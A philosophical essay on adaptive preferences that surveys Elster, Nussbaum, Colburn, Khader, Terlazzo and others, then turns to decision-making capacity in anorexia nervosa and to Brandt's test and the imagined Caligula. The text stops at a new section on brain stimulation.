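
In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (1982), the social theorist Jon Elster uses the story against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. He observes that, by this measure, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he was sure he would never get them, so his indifference is a poor argument for keeping them from him. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted in this way to a person's limited options.

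The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a real woman, Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala for decades. The kiln never promoted women and paid them less than men for heavier work. Jayamma did not protest or see her treatment as a wrong, but accepted it as the way things were.

Elster objects to how the fox changed his mind, while Nussbaum objects to what Jayamma accepts, because it is less than anyone has a right to expect.

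Jayamma's preferences may not have adapted. She would presumably have taken a man's wage if the kiln had offered it. Khader's survey of the debate, *Adaptive Preferences*, discusses the suggestion that many supposed adaptive preferences are self-interested responses to bad conditions. This could be true of Jayamma, who might have lost her job if she had protested. Resignation of this sort changes what a person expects but not what she wants. The dispute about adaptive preferences matters most when a person no longer wants better conditions, or never did.

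### How the fox changed his mind

Elster contrasts the fox with someone who practices character planning. For example, a violinist with arthritis knows she can no longer play and sets out to become fond of teaching. Her wants come to fit her options, just as the fox's do, but Elster thinks the fox has lost some autonomy and the violinist has not.

Elster has trouble saying why the fox's change differs from the violinist's. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds three explanations in Elster's work and rejects each as it stands. One is that the fox's change is "purely causal", but the violinist's change has causes as well. Another is that the fox adjusts unconsciously, but so does nearly everyone who gets hungry or sleepy, and an account of autonomy that ruled out those changes would be too strict.

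The remaining explanation is that drives shaped the fox's preference, whereas the violinist shaped hers in light of a preference about her own preferences. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife has learned from childhood that she should want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have disobedient wants, and the second preference unconsciously suppresses the first. A higher-order preference shapes what she wants, yet Friedman thinks she might be more autonomous if she heeded her dislike of washing the dishes.

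Colburn's own proposal is that the fox is subject to covert influence, meaning that he must be unaware of what explains his preference. The word "must" separates this proposal from a general ban on unconscious influence. On a natural reading, the fox could not think "I find these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour. The woman who moved to the coast for work, however, can think "I love it here because I have lived here for ten years" and love it no less. Similarly, a hungry person can know that hunger explains her desire for food and still want to eat.

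The test also settles the case of Ruth, who books a hypnotist to make her love running. The simpler process tests gave conflicting results for this case. In a note to the paper, Colburn allows that someone who fails at character planning might have an expert use covert techniques on her. Her decision to use these techniques is not itself covert.

Like Christman's test, though, this one can miss thorough brainwashing. If an explanation is covert only when learning it would destroy the preference, Beth passes the test as long as she would stay devoted to her work after hearing about the dean.

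Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, objects that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. Suppose a man takes up cycling out of envy of his brother. His love of cycling depends on this explanation staying hidden, because he would be too embarrassed to continue if he admitted it. Yet he is fit and cheerful, and it is hard to say what is defective about his preference.

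Colburn later made the test, a process condition, part of a theory of welfare. *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) proposes that the preferences whose satisfaction makes our lives go well are exactly those without covert explanations. On this view, satisfying the fox's new preference for some other food would not in itself make his life go better. Nor would satisfying the cyclist's wish to go cycling, although the exercise might still do him good. The conclusion about the cyclist seems harsh, since his wish fails the test only because of a little envy.

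In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) locates the fault in the fox's present state of mind. He argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. The fox has changed his view of this one bunch, but he still likes sweet, ripe fruit and ranks fruit for the same reasons as before. The violinist has revised her reasons along with her ranking. Bovens's account is close to a structural view and faces the usual objection, since a fox who stopped liking fruit altogether would be more coherent than Aesop's but would have lost more.

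### What Jayamma came to accept

Nussbaum objects only to some kinds of adaptation. A child who wants to fly like a bird and gives up the idea has adapted to his limits and spared himself frustration. Jayamma's case is different because fair pay, unlike flight, is a reasonable thing to want. Nussbaum thinks that telling such cases apart requires an account of what people are entitled to in the central areas of life.

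Martha Nussbaum proposes a list of central human capabilities, meaning real opportunities to be healthy, take part in politics, get an education and so on. She argues that governments should ensure that people have these opportunities but should not force anyone to use them. A woman who fasts for religious reasons still has the capability to be well nourished if there is food in the house.

In *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, Terlazzo (2014) reconstructs a definition of adaptive preferences from Nussbaum's writings, noting that Nussbaum never gives one herself. The clearest passage is about habit. Nussbaum says that "a habituated preference not to have one of the items on the list" carries no weight in social choice, but that an equally habituated preference to have the item does. So habit alone does not disqualify a preference. If Jayamma had grown up demanding equal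 pay purely out of habit, her demand would still count.

This suits Jayamma's circumstances better than the story of the fox does, though it looks arbitrary to anyone who cares only about process. The fox wanted the grapes and then stopped, but Jayamma may never have wanted a better job at the kiln, because no woman she knew had ever had one. If so, nobody could find the moment when her preferences adjusted.

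Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on gender and international development, thinks that process accounts fail more generally. *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (Khader 2009) argues that testing whether a person formed a preference autonomously picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance, and suggests that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good. Such tests appeal to development agencies because they would let an agency question a preference without taking sides about how people should live, but they might pick out too many preferences. A banker's son who has never considered carpentry has also adjusted, without noticing, to the options around him, yet development agencies don't question his preferences.

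In her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader offers a definition with three clauses. A preference is adaptive, in the sense that should worry anyone, if:

1. it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
2. she formed it under conditions that do not support basic flourishing;
3. we would expect her to change it under conditions that do.

The first clause is an outcome condition. It requires at least a rough idea of what a minimally good life contains, and Khader thinks this idea can leave room for cultures to differ about the rest. The second is a condition on how the preference formed. A monk from a comfortable family who chooses to go hungry may satisfy the first clause but does not satisfy the second.

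The third clause concerns whether the person would still have the preference under better conditions. Khader assumes that people generally want to flourish, so bad conditions are a likely explanation when someone seems not to. If the person would have the preference even under good conditions, that explanation fails, and Khader regards the preference as the person's own.

The definition is therefore a hybrid, and a preference must meet all three clauses. Its process condition, the second clause, is rather thin because it covers the circumstances in which the preference formed but not how it formed. It doesn't matter whether the person adapted unconsciously, reasoned her way to the preference or copied her mother. Jayamma's acceptance of lower pay fits the definition in each case, provided she would stop accepting it once she had enough to live on and had seen other women earn more.

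### Miriam and Owen

Elster's fox adapts without thinking and loses something good. Two harder cases separate these features.

Miriam's husband controls the household's money and makes its decisions. She considers leaving, talks to two women who left their own husbands, and works out that she would lose her home and probably her children. After months of thought she stays and accepts a subordinate role, because her alternatives are worse.

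Owen, a keen climber, loses the use of his legs in a fall. At first he wants only to walk again. He never plans a new life, but over two years he becomes absorbed in a choir and in coaching younger climbers, thinks less and less about his own climbing, and tells anyone who asks that his life is good.

| Account | Is Miriam's preference suspect? | Is Owen's preference suspect? |
|---|---|---|
| Elster: unconscious adjustment | No | Yes |
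| Colburn: covert influence | No | Only if he could not accept the explanation |
| Nussbaum: central goods | Yes, if she no longer values them | Only if he has stopped valuing an item on the list |
| Khader: hybrid definition | Probably | Probably not |

Miriam's case depends on whether what she wants has changed. If she still longs for an equal marriage and has merely chosen the least bad option, her preferences have not adapted, just as a man who hands his wallet to a robber has not come to want to give it away. Suppose instead that the longing makes her miserable, so she sets out to get rid of it and eventually succeeds.

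Miriam's change looks like character planning. Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry that Elster cannot distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone with drastically reduced options consciously eliminates the desires that make her unhappy. Miriam also passes Colburn's test, since she knows exactly why she stopped wanting equality. Yet it would be odd to conclude that nothing is wrong. A process theorist can reply that nothing is wrong with Miriam's reasoning, but that the people who left her with those options wronged her.

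Khader's definition leads to a different conclusion. Having no say over money or family decisions is arguably incompatible with basic flourishing, Miriam came to accept it under bad conditions, and she would probably want more if she could leave without losing her children. But it does not follow that anyone should try to change her mind. Khader recommends paying attention to structural barriers, and Miriam could use a lawyer and some money of her own rather than help with her self-respect. In the meantime, a friend has good reason to defer to her decision to stay, because Miriam has studied her options more carefully.

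In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled people. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent. The interviews could not show how satisfied the same people had been before becoming disabled. Richard Lucas (2007) used panel surveys that followed 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. In this group and a smaller British one, life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the severity of the disability, and on average it recovered little.

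Together, these findings suggest that plenty of disabled people live well, but that people who become disabled do not usually regain all of their earlier satisfaction. The findings also concern only satisfaction, and someone can be satisfied with his life and still want very much to walk. Owen's report is credible as an account of his own experience, but it is not grounds for assuming that every newly disabled person will come to feel as he does.

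Elster's test gives the wrong result here. Owen's preferences shifted without deliberation because an option had closed, so he is in the fox's position, and a strict reading of the test would discount his account of his own life. Colburn's test does better because Owen can comfortably say "I stopped caring so much about climbing because I could no longer climb." He would sound more like the fox if he insisted that climbing had always been a childish waste of time.

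An outcome theorist can defend Owen's preferences by pointing out that music, friendship and useful work are good things to want. This defence depends on which goods the theorist lists. Nussbaum's list includes being able to move freely from place to place, which Owen still wants and may have with a wheelchair and ramps. If a list included walking, his indifference to walking would look like damage, but the theorist would then be assuming that life without walking is bad in order to dismiss the testimony of someone who lives that way.

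A man with the same injury might gradually stop wanting to leave his flat or see anyone, and also say that he is fine. He would have adapted just as unconsciously as Owen did, and might accept the explanation just as calmly. Colburn's test would give the same result for both men, but Khader's first clause distinguishes them, which is a good reason to think that some judgement about outcomes is needed.

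### Growing fond of what pressure imposed

Richard Pettigrew, the philosopher who proposed weighing a person's past, present and future selves, has tried to rescue a process account by looking more closely at the mechanisms that form preferences. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), his essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog, opens with a case in which you admire an ornament in someone's house and she offers it to you. She is generous because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. Her generosity is genuine, and she endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew still thinks it would be wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if you had threatened her.

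Since altruism is often admirable, he argues that the problem must be the history of her preference, specifically the strong, unjust social pressure behind it, rather than its content. His question is therefore about deference. Her consent would normally release you from the duty to leave her property alone, but here it does so only partly.

Some preferences formed under unjust pressure still support full consent. Pettigrew imagines Holt, who never wanted children but has one because society punishes the childless and Holt's partner insists. Looking after the child makes Holt pay close attention to things that once seemed dull. Holt comes to see a repetitive game as a way to bond with the child, and so comes to value being a parent. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew regards that consent as fully effective.

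Pettigrew explains this by how far each mechanism lets people decide for themselves what to value. The woman with the ornament came to want what her family demanded because a real preference protected her better than a pretence she might have failed to keep up. She had little freedom to decide for herself. Pettigrew's other example is a patient who agrees to risky surgery after a lifetime of hearing that only productive lives have value. That patient may have been free to think otherwise but lacked what that required, such as familiarity with other ways of valuing a life. Holt was also under pressure, but could still make up their own mind about what parenthood was like.

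This handles Owen well. He never deliberated, but his new life held his attention as Holt's child did, and no unjust pressure made him enjoy singing. It also helps a process theorist with Miriam's case. She reasoned impeccably, but she gave up her wish for equality to protect herself from a situation that left her little choice, so her husband should be slow to treat her contentment as permission. Jayamma paid attention to carrying bricks for decades but never encountered the alternatives that might have changed her view of her pay.

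The two mechanisms can operate at the same time. Parenthood is much easier for someone who enjoys it, so Holt also had a strong protective motive to start enjoying it. Pettigrew can stipulate that attention caused the change, but a doctor or social worker deciding how much weight to give a real person's consent usually can't tell which mechanism was responsible, and neither can the person.

### Two kinds of disrespect

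Calling someone's preference adaptive means giving less weight than usual to what she says she wants. Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that this may deny her. A state denies her primary recognition respect if it forces her to live against her convictions. It denies her secondary recognition respect if it refuses to recognise her as an authority on her own good, even if it lets her do as she likes.

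Nussbaum's list secures the first kind of respect, because it consists of opportunities that people may decline, but Terlazzo argues that it cannot secure the second. If the state adopts the list as a statement of what makes a life fully human, it tells everyone who disagrees that they have failed to understand their own lives. Following John Rawls, Nussbaum later tried to avoid this by presenting the list as a political agreement that people with different ideas of the good life could share.

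According to Terlazzo, Nussbaum's idea of capability conflicts with that solution. To have the capability to read, a person needs books and must have learned how to read. Other capabilities seem to require values as well as skills. Someone raised to think only of himself, who sees no point in caring for others, is in a sense unable to care for them. But if people have a capability only when they value it, nobody can properly decline an item on the list without first agreeing that it is good.

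Terlazzo points out an unpleasant consequence of counting preferences as adaptive only if they have a background of deprivation. Two women might both believe, after careful thought, that women should not go to school, though one grew up without a school and the other had an excellent education. Only the first woman's belief would be adaptive, and it would remain so however much she later read and reflected, until she changed her mind. The state would then disregard the woman it had already failed and listen to the well-educated woman.

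Khader's third clause avoids this result. If the first woman keeps her belief under good conditions, it stops counting as adaptive. Terlazzo still objects to the first clause, which commits Khader to a view of what human flourishing is. Terlazzo suggests instead that adaptive preferences are those that people would be very unlikely to want to have if they reflected on them in better circumstances. Lists like Nussbaum's could help identify obstacles to such reflection without implying that someone who rejects an item is mistaken.

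But "better circumstances" also needs a standard. If better circumstances include working legs, Owen might never have cared much about the choir, and his preference begins to look adaptive. If they mean time, money and accessible buildings, he would probably keep it. Terlazzo can say that the relevant circumstances are those that leave a person room to think, which favours the second reading. This standard is less controversial than a full account of flourishing, but someone still has to decide which opportunities a person needs to think freely.

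Terlazzo's second kind of respect also has a drawback. She cites the claim in the American Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal as an example of how a state can take sides on the truth about value. By her reasoning, a state that affirms human equality fails to respect citizens who sincerely believe in hereditary rank. She allows that other obligations may sometimes outweigh this kind of respect, and affirming equality seems a good candidate for such an obligation.

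Khader makes the charge of disrespect against autonomy-based definitions. On the view Khader defends, they are especially likely to lead outsiders to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. I think—

 a woman begins, and the official listening to her has already put the thought down to her upbringing. If he tells her only that she is mistaken, she can argue back. If he tells her that the opinion is not really hers, every argument she offers will look to him like another symptom. Both definitions can license condescension, but this kind is harder to answer.

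### Whether adaptation matters in itself

Some philosophers think adaptive preferences don't deserve their bad reputation. In 2009, before his reply to Colburn, Bruckner argued that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. He does not require her to know everything about the alternatives, which hardly anyone could, and he leaves open how much reflection is enough.

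Owen and Miriam would both pass this test easily. The difficult case is Friedman's obedient wife, who endorses obedience because her upbringing shaped her standards as well as her wants. Some harmful values also survive reflection when people are ill.

Dale Dorsey goes further in a 2017 paper, calling adaptive preferences a red herring because the fact that a preference has adapted does not explain what is wrong with it. The examples give him considerable support. Owen and the child who gives up on flying have both adapted, and neither seems worse off for it. The well-educated woman who thinks women should stay away from school has not adapted to deprivation, but her preference is no better for her or her daughters than the same preference in a woman who never had a school.

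Critics of adaptive preferences also differ in what they want to explain. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, separates accounts that belong to theories of well-being from political accounts, which aim to help reduce oppression. Dorsey's point is strongest against the first kind. A theory of well-being has to explain what makes Jayamma's life go worse, and her low pay and exhausting work explain this better than her adaptation does.

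A political account can make a more limited claim that doesn't depend on a view of autonomy or the human good. An employer who defends unequal pay by pointing out that the women don't complain is treating their silence as evidence that the arrangement suits them. If they stopped hoping for better because better was never on offer, their silence is weak evidence. Adaptation therefore undermines the employer's argument without showing that the women are irrational or that their preferences are bad. In Jayamma's case, offering her the brick-moulding job at a man's wage and seeing whether she took it would have been a simple way to get better evidence.

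## Clear reasoning in defence of a harmful preference

Jayamma might have wanted more if the kiln had offered it. Other people know what they are giving up and can explain why, yet keep a preference that may kill them. Doctors see this in some patients with anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people starve themselves and dread gaining weight. If a clear, well-informed defence were enough to make a preference legitimate, doctors would have to accept these patients' refusal to eat.

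### What the patients understood

In *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. They also gave the patients the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), the standard interview for testing whether someone can consent to treatment or refuse it. It assesses how a patient makes her decision rather than which treatment option she chooses. The interviewer checks whether she understands the information, reasons with it, appreciates that it applies to her and can express a choice (van Elburg, Danner and colleagues, 2021, *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*).

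The patients did well on the MacCAT-T. Grisso and Appelbaum, who developed the test, write in *Appreciating anorexia* (2006) that the patients generally understood the illness and its possible consequences, had no difficulty reasoning about treatment and did not deny that they had a disorder. Vollmann, in *But I Don't Feel It* (2006), finds this surprising, since in studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia the MacCAT-T had classed more patients as impaired than other methods, such as clinical judgement. In the anorexia study, the researchers suspected that the test was missing something.

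In the interviews, patients said that their values had changed, along with their sense of who they were. According to Jefferson's account of the findings in *'Terminal Anorexia', treatment refusal and decision making capacity*, the illness can lead patients to care more about avoiding weight gain than about anything else, including their health and their lives. They do not necessarily want to die. In *Clarifying Capacity*, Holroyd quotes an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, who suggested that patients may refuse treatment because death and disability matter less to them than the anorexia does. Participants in that study knew the facts so well that they found it patronising to go through them again.

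One patient did say she didn't believe she could die, although she knew the medical facts. Her doubt was about a fact, so better evidence might have removed it. It is much less clear what evidence could change the mind of someone who accepts that she may die and still puts thinness first.

Ten patients are too few for statistics, but Isis Elzakkers and colleagues later assessed 70 women who were 27 years old on average and had been ill for nearly nine years. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity, and the MacCAT-T gave similar totals of 43 and 25. Yager, Gaudiani and Treem (2022), in *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*, use these figures to argue that anorexia does not in general remove the capacity to decide. They have a stake in this, since Yager and Gaudiani had proposed that some patients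 with capacity should be able to choose palliative care. The figures support their argument, but about a third of the women were judged to have diminished capacity.

Van Elburg and colleagues, who include Elzakkers, trace the difficulty mainly to appreciation. A patient may know that starvation kills without feeling that the risk applies to her. The women with diminished capacity still scored lower on appreciation as they gained weight, so their low weight is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to *Alexithymia and Treatment Outcome in Anorexia Nervosa*, a literature review, these women were also still moderately ill at follow-up, while those with full capacity had only mild anorexia.

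Research also suggests that patients can change their minds in retrospect about compulsion. This research was the background to *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010), an interview study of 29 young women. Such changes are some reason to doubt that a patient's refusal expressed a settled view. They are weaker evidence than they look, because a recovered patient judges with values that the treatment may have helped to restore, and nobody can interview the patients who died.

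Jefferson distinguishes patients who endorse thinness from patients who would like to recover but are too frightened to eat. A frightened patient may lack control over her decision, and most process theorists could easily say so. The harder case for them is a patient who has full capacity and stands by her preference for thinness.

### Acquiring a value and reasoning about it

"Process" can refer to how someone acquired a preference or to how well she reasons about it now. Mele's and Christman's tests largely concern acquisition. The MacCAT-T assesses only present reasoning, so Ruth could easily pass a similar interview about running despite having been hypnotised.

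The patient who stands by her ranking may therefore pass a test of how she reasons but fail a test of how she acquired her values. She fails the second test if the illness changed her values in a way that bypassed her judgement, which is partly plausible. According to guidance for carers that Jefferson quotes, brain damage from starvation makes it harder for people to change, but she adds that there is evidence the brain changes are reversible.

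But patients also take part in what happens to them. Evans reports in *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values* that they typically see self-starvation as an achievement. Someone who eats less for months because she admires restraint is cultivating a value, much as Daniel cultivated his taste for jazz. Jefferson describes a gradual slide in which people still think they control their behaviour when they no longer do. These people are more like Mele's Alice, who chose her heroin addiction and then could not get rid of it, than like Beth.

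### Illness or danger?

When a hospital feeds a patient through a tube against her will, the staff might be discounting her refusal because illness caused it or because it could kill her. Other cases have only one of these features. A woman has a heart attack and comes out of hospital less ambitious and fonder of her garden. Illness changed her values, but no cardiologist would try to overrule her new preferences. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion has a preference that could kill him, but illness didn't cause it, and many people think doctors should respect his refusal. Doctors seem to become suspicious only when a preference has both features, in which case medical practice follows something like a hybrid account.

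Surveys of professionals fit this reading fairly well. *Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa* reports how members of Japanese mental health review boards judged one case. Of 73 respondents, 48 thought the patient had capacity, but 40 of those 48 said the boards should not respect her refusal. Danger apparently mattered to them whatever they thought of her reasoning, although most of the 48 had rated her capacity as partly impaired, which may have influenced some of them. Of the 25 who thought she lacked capacity, 22 cited symptoms of the illness, such as her desire to be thin, as their reason.

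Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, asked doctors who treat eating disorders whether patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions. Only 23 per cent in Japan, 32 per cent in the United Kingdom and 35 per cent in the United States said yes. Those doctors put more emphasis on "pathological" values than their colleagues did.

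Tan and colleagues agree that clinicians should not prescribe values, so a strange value is not in itself a sign of incapacity. But they argue that if a value clearly arises from a mental disorder rather than from the person, it is not authentically hers, and it casts doubt on her competence when it affects her decisions about treatment. They identify such values by comparing what a patient valued before the illness with what she values at its height.

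Like other historical views of ownership, this one is hard to apply to young people. If a girl fell ill at twelve, what she cared about before then won't settle whether her present values are her own.

Evans objects to the label "pathological" because psychiatrists decide which values it covers. They therefore can't use it to show that overriding a patient is anything more than one side winning a disagreement about values. Rosiel Elwyn, who has been treated for anorexia, reports in *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* (2023) that some critics find capacity assessments circular, because the assessors presume incapacity from the anorexia. An observer of an English court hearing, quoted in the Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024), also wondered whether any patient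 with anorexia could count as having capacity. She thought that if anybody did, it was the eloquent woman in this case.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs these decisions in England and Wales, requires a person to be able to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. An unwise decision alone does not show that she lacks these abilities. Holroyd argues that the weighing requirement nevertheless depends on substantive values. A patient with a consistent and stable ranking has, in a formal sense, weighed everything, so an assessor who says that she can't weigh the information must mean that she gives too much weight to thinness and too little to survival.

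Hill Dickinson's *Anorexia nervosa and capacity*, a law firm's summary of one judgment, describes a woman known as Beatrice who fully understood that she would die if she went on eating 260 calories a day. The judge still found that her anorexia left her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating more. But a devout Jehovah's Witness might also refuse a blood transfusion no matter how many years of life it would add, and it is hard to say what ability the Witness has that Beatrice lacked.

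The philosopher Adrienne Martin, whom Holroyd discusses, answers that the Witness may lack capacity too, because his religious beliefs may prevent him from assessing the risks accurately. She thinks doctors should sometimes respect his decision anyway, because those beliefs help to unify his values and actions. Holroyd replies that the values and actions of a patient who has lived with anorexia for years may be just as unified. She may regard the anorexia as part of herself and endorse her wish to avoid food.

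In *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence* (2006), Louis Charland argues that the interview study may show that the MacCAT-T is not a valid measure of competence for some patients with anorexia. Jefferson reports that Charland elsewhere describes late-stage anorexia as a passion that takes over a person's feelings and thinking, so that her arguments merely rationalise it. This could be true of many patients, but it would need support apart from the conclusions they reach, since anyone can call an opponent's arguments rationalisations.

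Jefferson thinks it would be more honest to justify treatment by its benefit to the patient than to make dubious claims about what she really wants. Doctors would have to say openly that they are overriding her for her own good, and show that the treatment is likely to help. This seems right for patients who endorse their values and reason well about them. When a patient is clearly afraid or clearly fails to appreciate her situation, doctors can still point to a fault in how she decides.

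### Caligula passes Brandt's test

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and Sharon Street discuss an imaginary Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no mistakes in logic, and has perfectly coherent values. A defender of the process account can always suspect that something is wrong with how a patient came by her values, but Caligula's case leaves no room for this suspicion.

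Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) sets a demanding test for desires. A desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings all the relevant available information to mind, vividly and repeatedly. The procedure is meant to be free of values, so it involves no praise or scolding. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a book chapter on the theory, illustrates this with a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 he will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. If he pictures that fear often enough, he may stop wanting to smoke. Brandt also recommended the test for everyday choices. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses an example in which a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after the therapy.

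Information changes the smoker's desire because he already cares about not being terrified at 60. Caligula has no such concern for his victims. He wants them to suffer, so picturing their pain in detail does not change his desire.

Brandt hoped that people who underwent the therapy would choose to live under a broadly utilitarian moral code. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this choice depends mainly on their already being benevolent. The therapy may help kind people act on their kindness more consistently, but it would not necessarily make anyone kind.

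Brandt's therapy could even make someone worse. Gibbard and Street describe Caligula as simply having his preference, but suppose he starts out divided. As a boy he enjoys hurting people but flinches at their screams, because a nurse used to slap him whenever he made his sister cry. The therapy is aimed at accidental childhood associations like this one. When Caligula goes through it as an adult, the flinching fades and the enjoyment remains. Unlike Mele's Chuck, who set out to get rid of his guilt, Caligula only looked hard at the facts.

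Brandt could hope that the enjoyment has an equally accidental origin and would also fade, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it would.

Doctors may notice a resemblance between Caligula and their patients, many of whom have heard the facts about starvation many times. The resemblance is imperfect because Caligula has taken in all the facts, while a starving or terrified person may never take them in as vividly as Brandt requires.

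### Four responses

The Caligula case allows at least four responses. His preference change might be legitimate and still produce a bad preference. A good process might require responsiveness to moral reasons, which he lacks. Perhaps no real person would end up like him. Or perhaps his case shows that we should judge legitimacy by outcome.

All four allow other people to stop him from torturing anyone and to refuse to help him, because his victims have claims of their own. They differ over whether others may try to change him back, and over people who harm only themselves.

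| Response | Trying to change Caligula back | A patient who reasons clearly and refuses food |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate change, bad preference | By argument, or with his consent; other methods only if protecting victims requires them | Others may plead with her and refuse to help her starve, but have little ground for forcing her to eat |
| A good process responds to moral reasons | Permissible in principle, as the repair of a defect in his judgement | Depends on whether the reasons include her own good |
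| No real person would end there | By appealing to whatever kinder values he still has | Others should look for values of hers that favour eating, and keep her alive while they look |
| Judge by outcome | By any method that does more good than harm | Others may force her to eat if she will be better off |

On the first response, Caligula is like an honestly elected tyrant. His preference is appalling even though nobody manipulated him and he may be delighted with his life, and we can call it bad without finding a mistake in his thinking. Gibbard's own theory allows people to agree that someone's plan makes sense and still call it incorrect. Kurth's *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* gives examples in which the planner had a false but well-supported belief or trusted a bad adviser. Neither is true of Caligula, so the objection has to be to what he wants.

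It is hard to say how much the legitimacy of Caligula's change should count. If Ruth's honest route to gambling gave her brother a reason to respect her decision, Caligula's route seems to give everyone a small reason to respect his, which the victims' suffering outweighs. It is more natural to think that he has no claim to such respect at all. A process theorist can agree by holding that we should defer to people only on matters that are theirs to decide. Ruth may gamble with her own money, but Caligula has no authority over anyone else's body. The legitimacy of his change still gives him some protection. For example, it would be wrong for a jailer who already has him safely locked up to hypnotise him covertly just to improve him.

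This limit deals with the case of Caligula but still lets the patient decide whether to eat. Some people will accept that, and others will see it as a reason to reject the response.

The second response is that Caligula's process wasn't good, because he missed the most important fact about suffering, that it is a reason not to cause it. But he does respond to suffering, by treating it as a reason to go on. To call this a failure, a process theorist has to specify that suffering counts against causing it, and so has to have decided in advance that a good process doesn't end in a desire to torture. Assessors reason the same way when they conclude from a patient's ranking that she can't weigh information.

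A weaker requirement would be only that a person can understand moral reasons, whether or not he accepts them. This presupposes less of the conclusion, but Caligula could meet it, because he might understand every argument his victims make and remain unmoved.

The strong version may still be right. If suffering is a reason against causing it, whatever anyone wants, then somebody who can't see this is missing something, and the standard can reasonably require people to see it. But the theorist then has to give up the claim that the process account is neutral between values. The strong version also carries a practical risk, because people who are sure of their own values can treat those who disagree as defective and in need of correction. Holroyd notices a milder form of this in medicine, where someone who makes a conventional choice may never have to justify it.

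A requirement that covers only moral reasons is not enough in the patient's case, because she isn't wronging anyone, at least not in the way Caligula is. It must also cover her reasons to look after herself. The theorist then has to say how much survival should matter to her, which is what she and her doctors were arguing about.

Street relies partly on the third response. She holds that a person's reasons for action depend on their own values, so she has to allow that an ideally coherent Caligula could have reason to torture. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a blog by the philosopher John Danaher, summarises her defence as saying that hardly any actual human being could be perfectly coherent. She adds that if we imagined such a person in full and vivid detail, his reasons would probably seem less counterintuitive.

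When a real person defends a harmful preference, it is useful to look for other values they hold that conflict with it. *The ability to value*, a recent paper on capacity, points out that many patients with anorexia report conflicting values. A patient may prize thinness and also not want to die. Someone who wants to change her mind can start from her wish not to die without bypassing her judgement. Similarly, a real tyrant may love his daughter, and someone trying to change his mind could start from that love.

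The appeal to incoherence is weaker as an answer to the problem. Kind people aren't perfectly coherent either, so incoherence can't explain why we should discount cruel preferences in particular. A man torn between kindness and cruelty can also become more coherent by dropping his kindness, as Caligula did when he stopped flinching. And a process theorist who says that good reasoning never leads to cruelty is relying on a prediction about human psychology, and would have to choose another response if even one person proved it wrong.

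That leaves the outcome account, which doesn't have to explain where Caligula went wrong. On this account, the terrible suffering his preference causes is enough to condemn the change. The account can't use his own satisfaction as its only measure, because by that measure he is thriving, but it can count the harm to his victims. It also allows people to alter his desires without his consent, if this does less harm than leaving him as he is or locking him up for life. An outcome theorist who values autonomy would count its loss as a harm, but a fairly small one in Caligula's case.

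The same permission is more troubling when a person endangers only herself, because it covers the Witness as well as the patient. An outcome theorist could try to protect the Witness by arguing that living against his faith would be worse for him than death. But a patient who identifies with her anorexia might say something similar about gaining weight. The theorist would then have to explain why only the Witness is right about what makes life worth living.

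Judging by outcome does not always favour treatment either. Van Elburg and colleagues report that patients generally support compulsory treatment when their lives are in danger. They also cite Danish data showing that it became unproductive and sometimes traumatic for patients who had been through many treatments with no period of good health in between. Jefferson describes a British case in which a severely malnourished 19-year-old woman asked to stop treatment and go home to die. The court found that she lacked the capacity to make this decision, but allowed her to go home because treatment was unlikely to succeed and stopping it was in her best interests.

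## Preferences changed by brain stimulation and medication

Caligula could consider every relevant fact and still want to torture people. An electrode or a drug, by contrast, can change what someone wants without giving them any reason, and the new preference may be harmless or one they are glad to have.

### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

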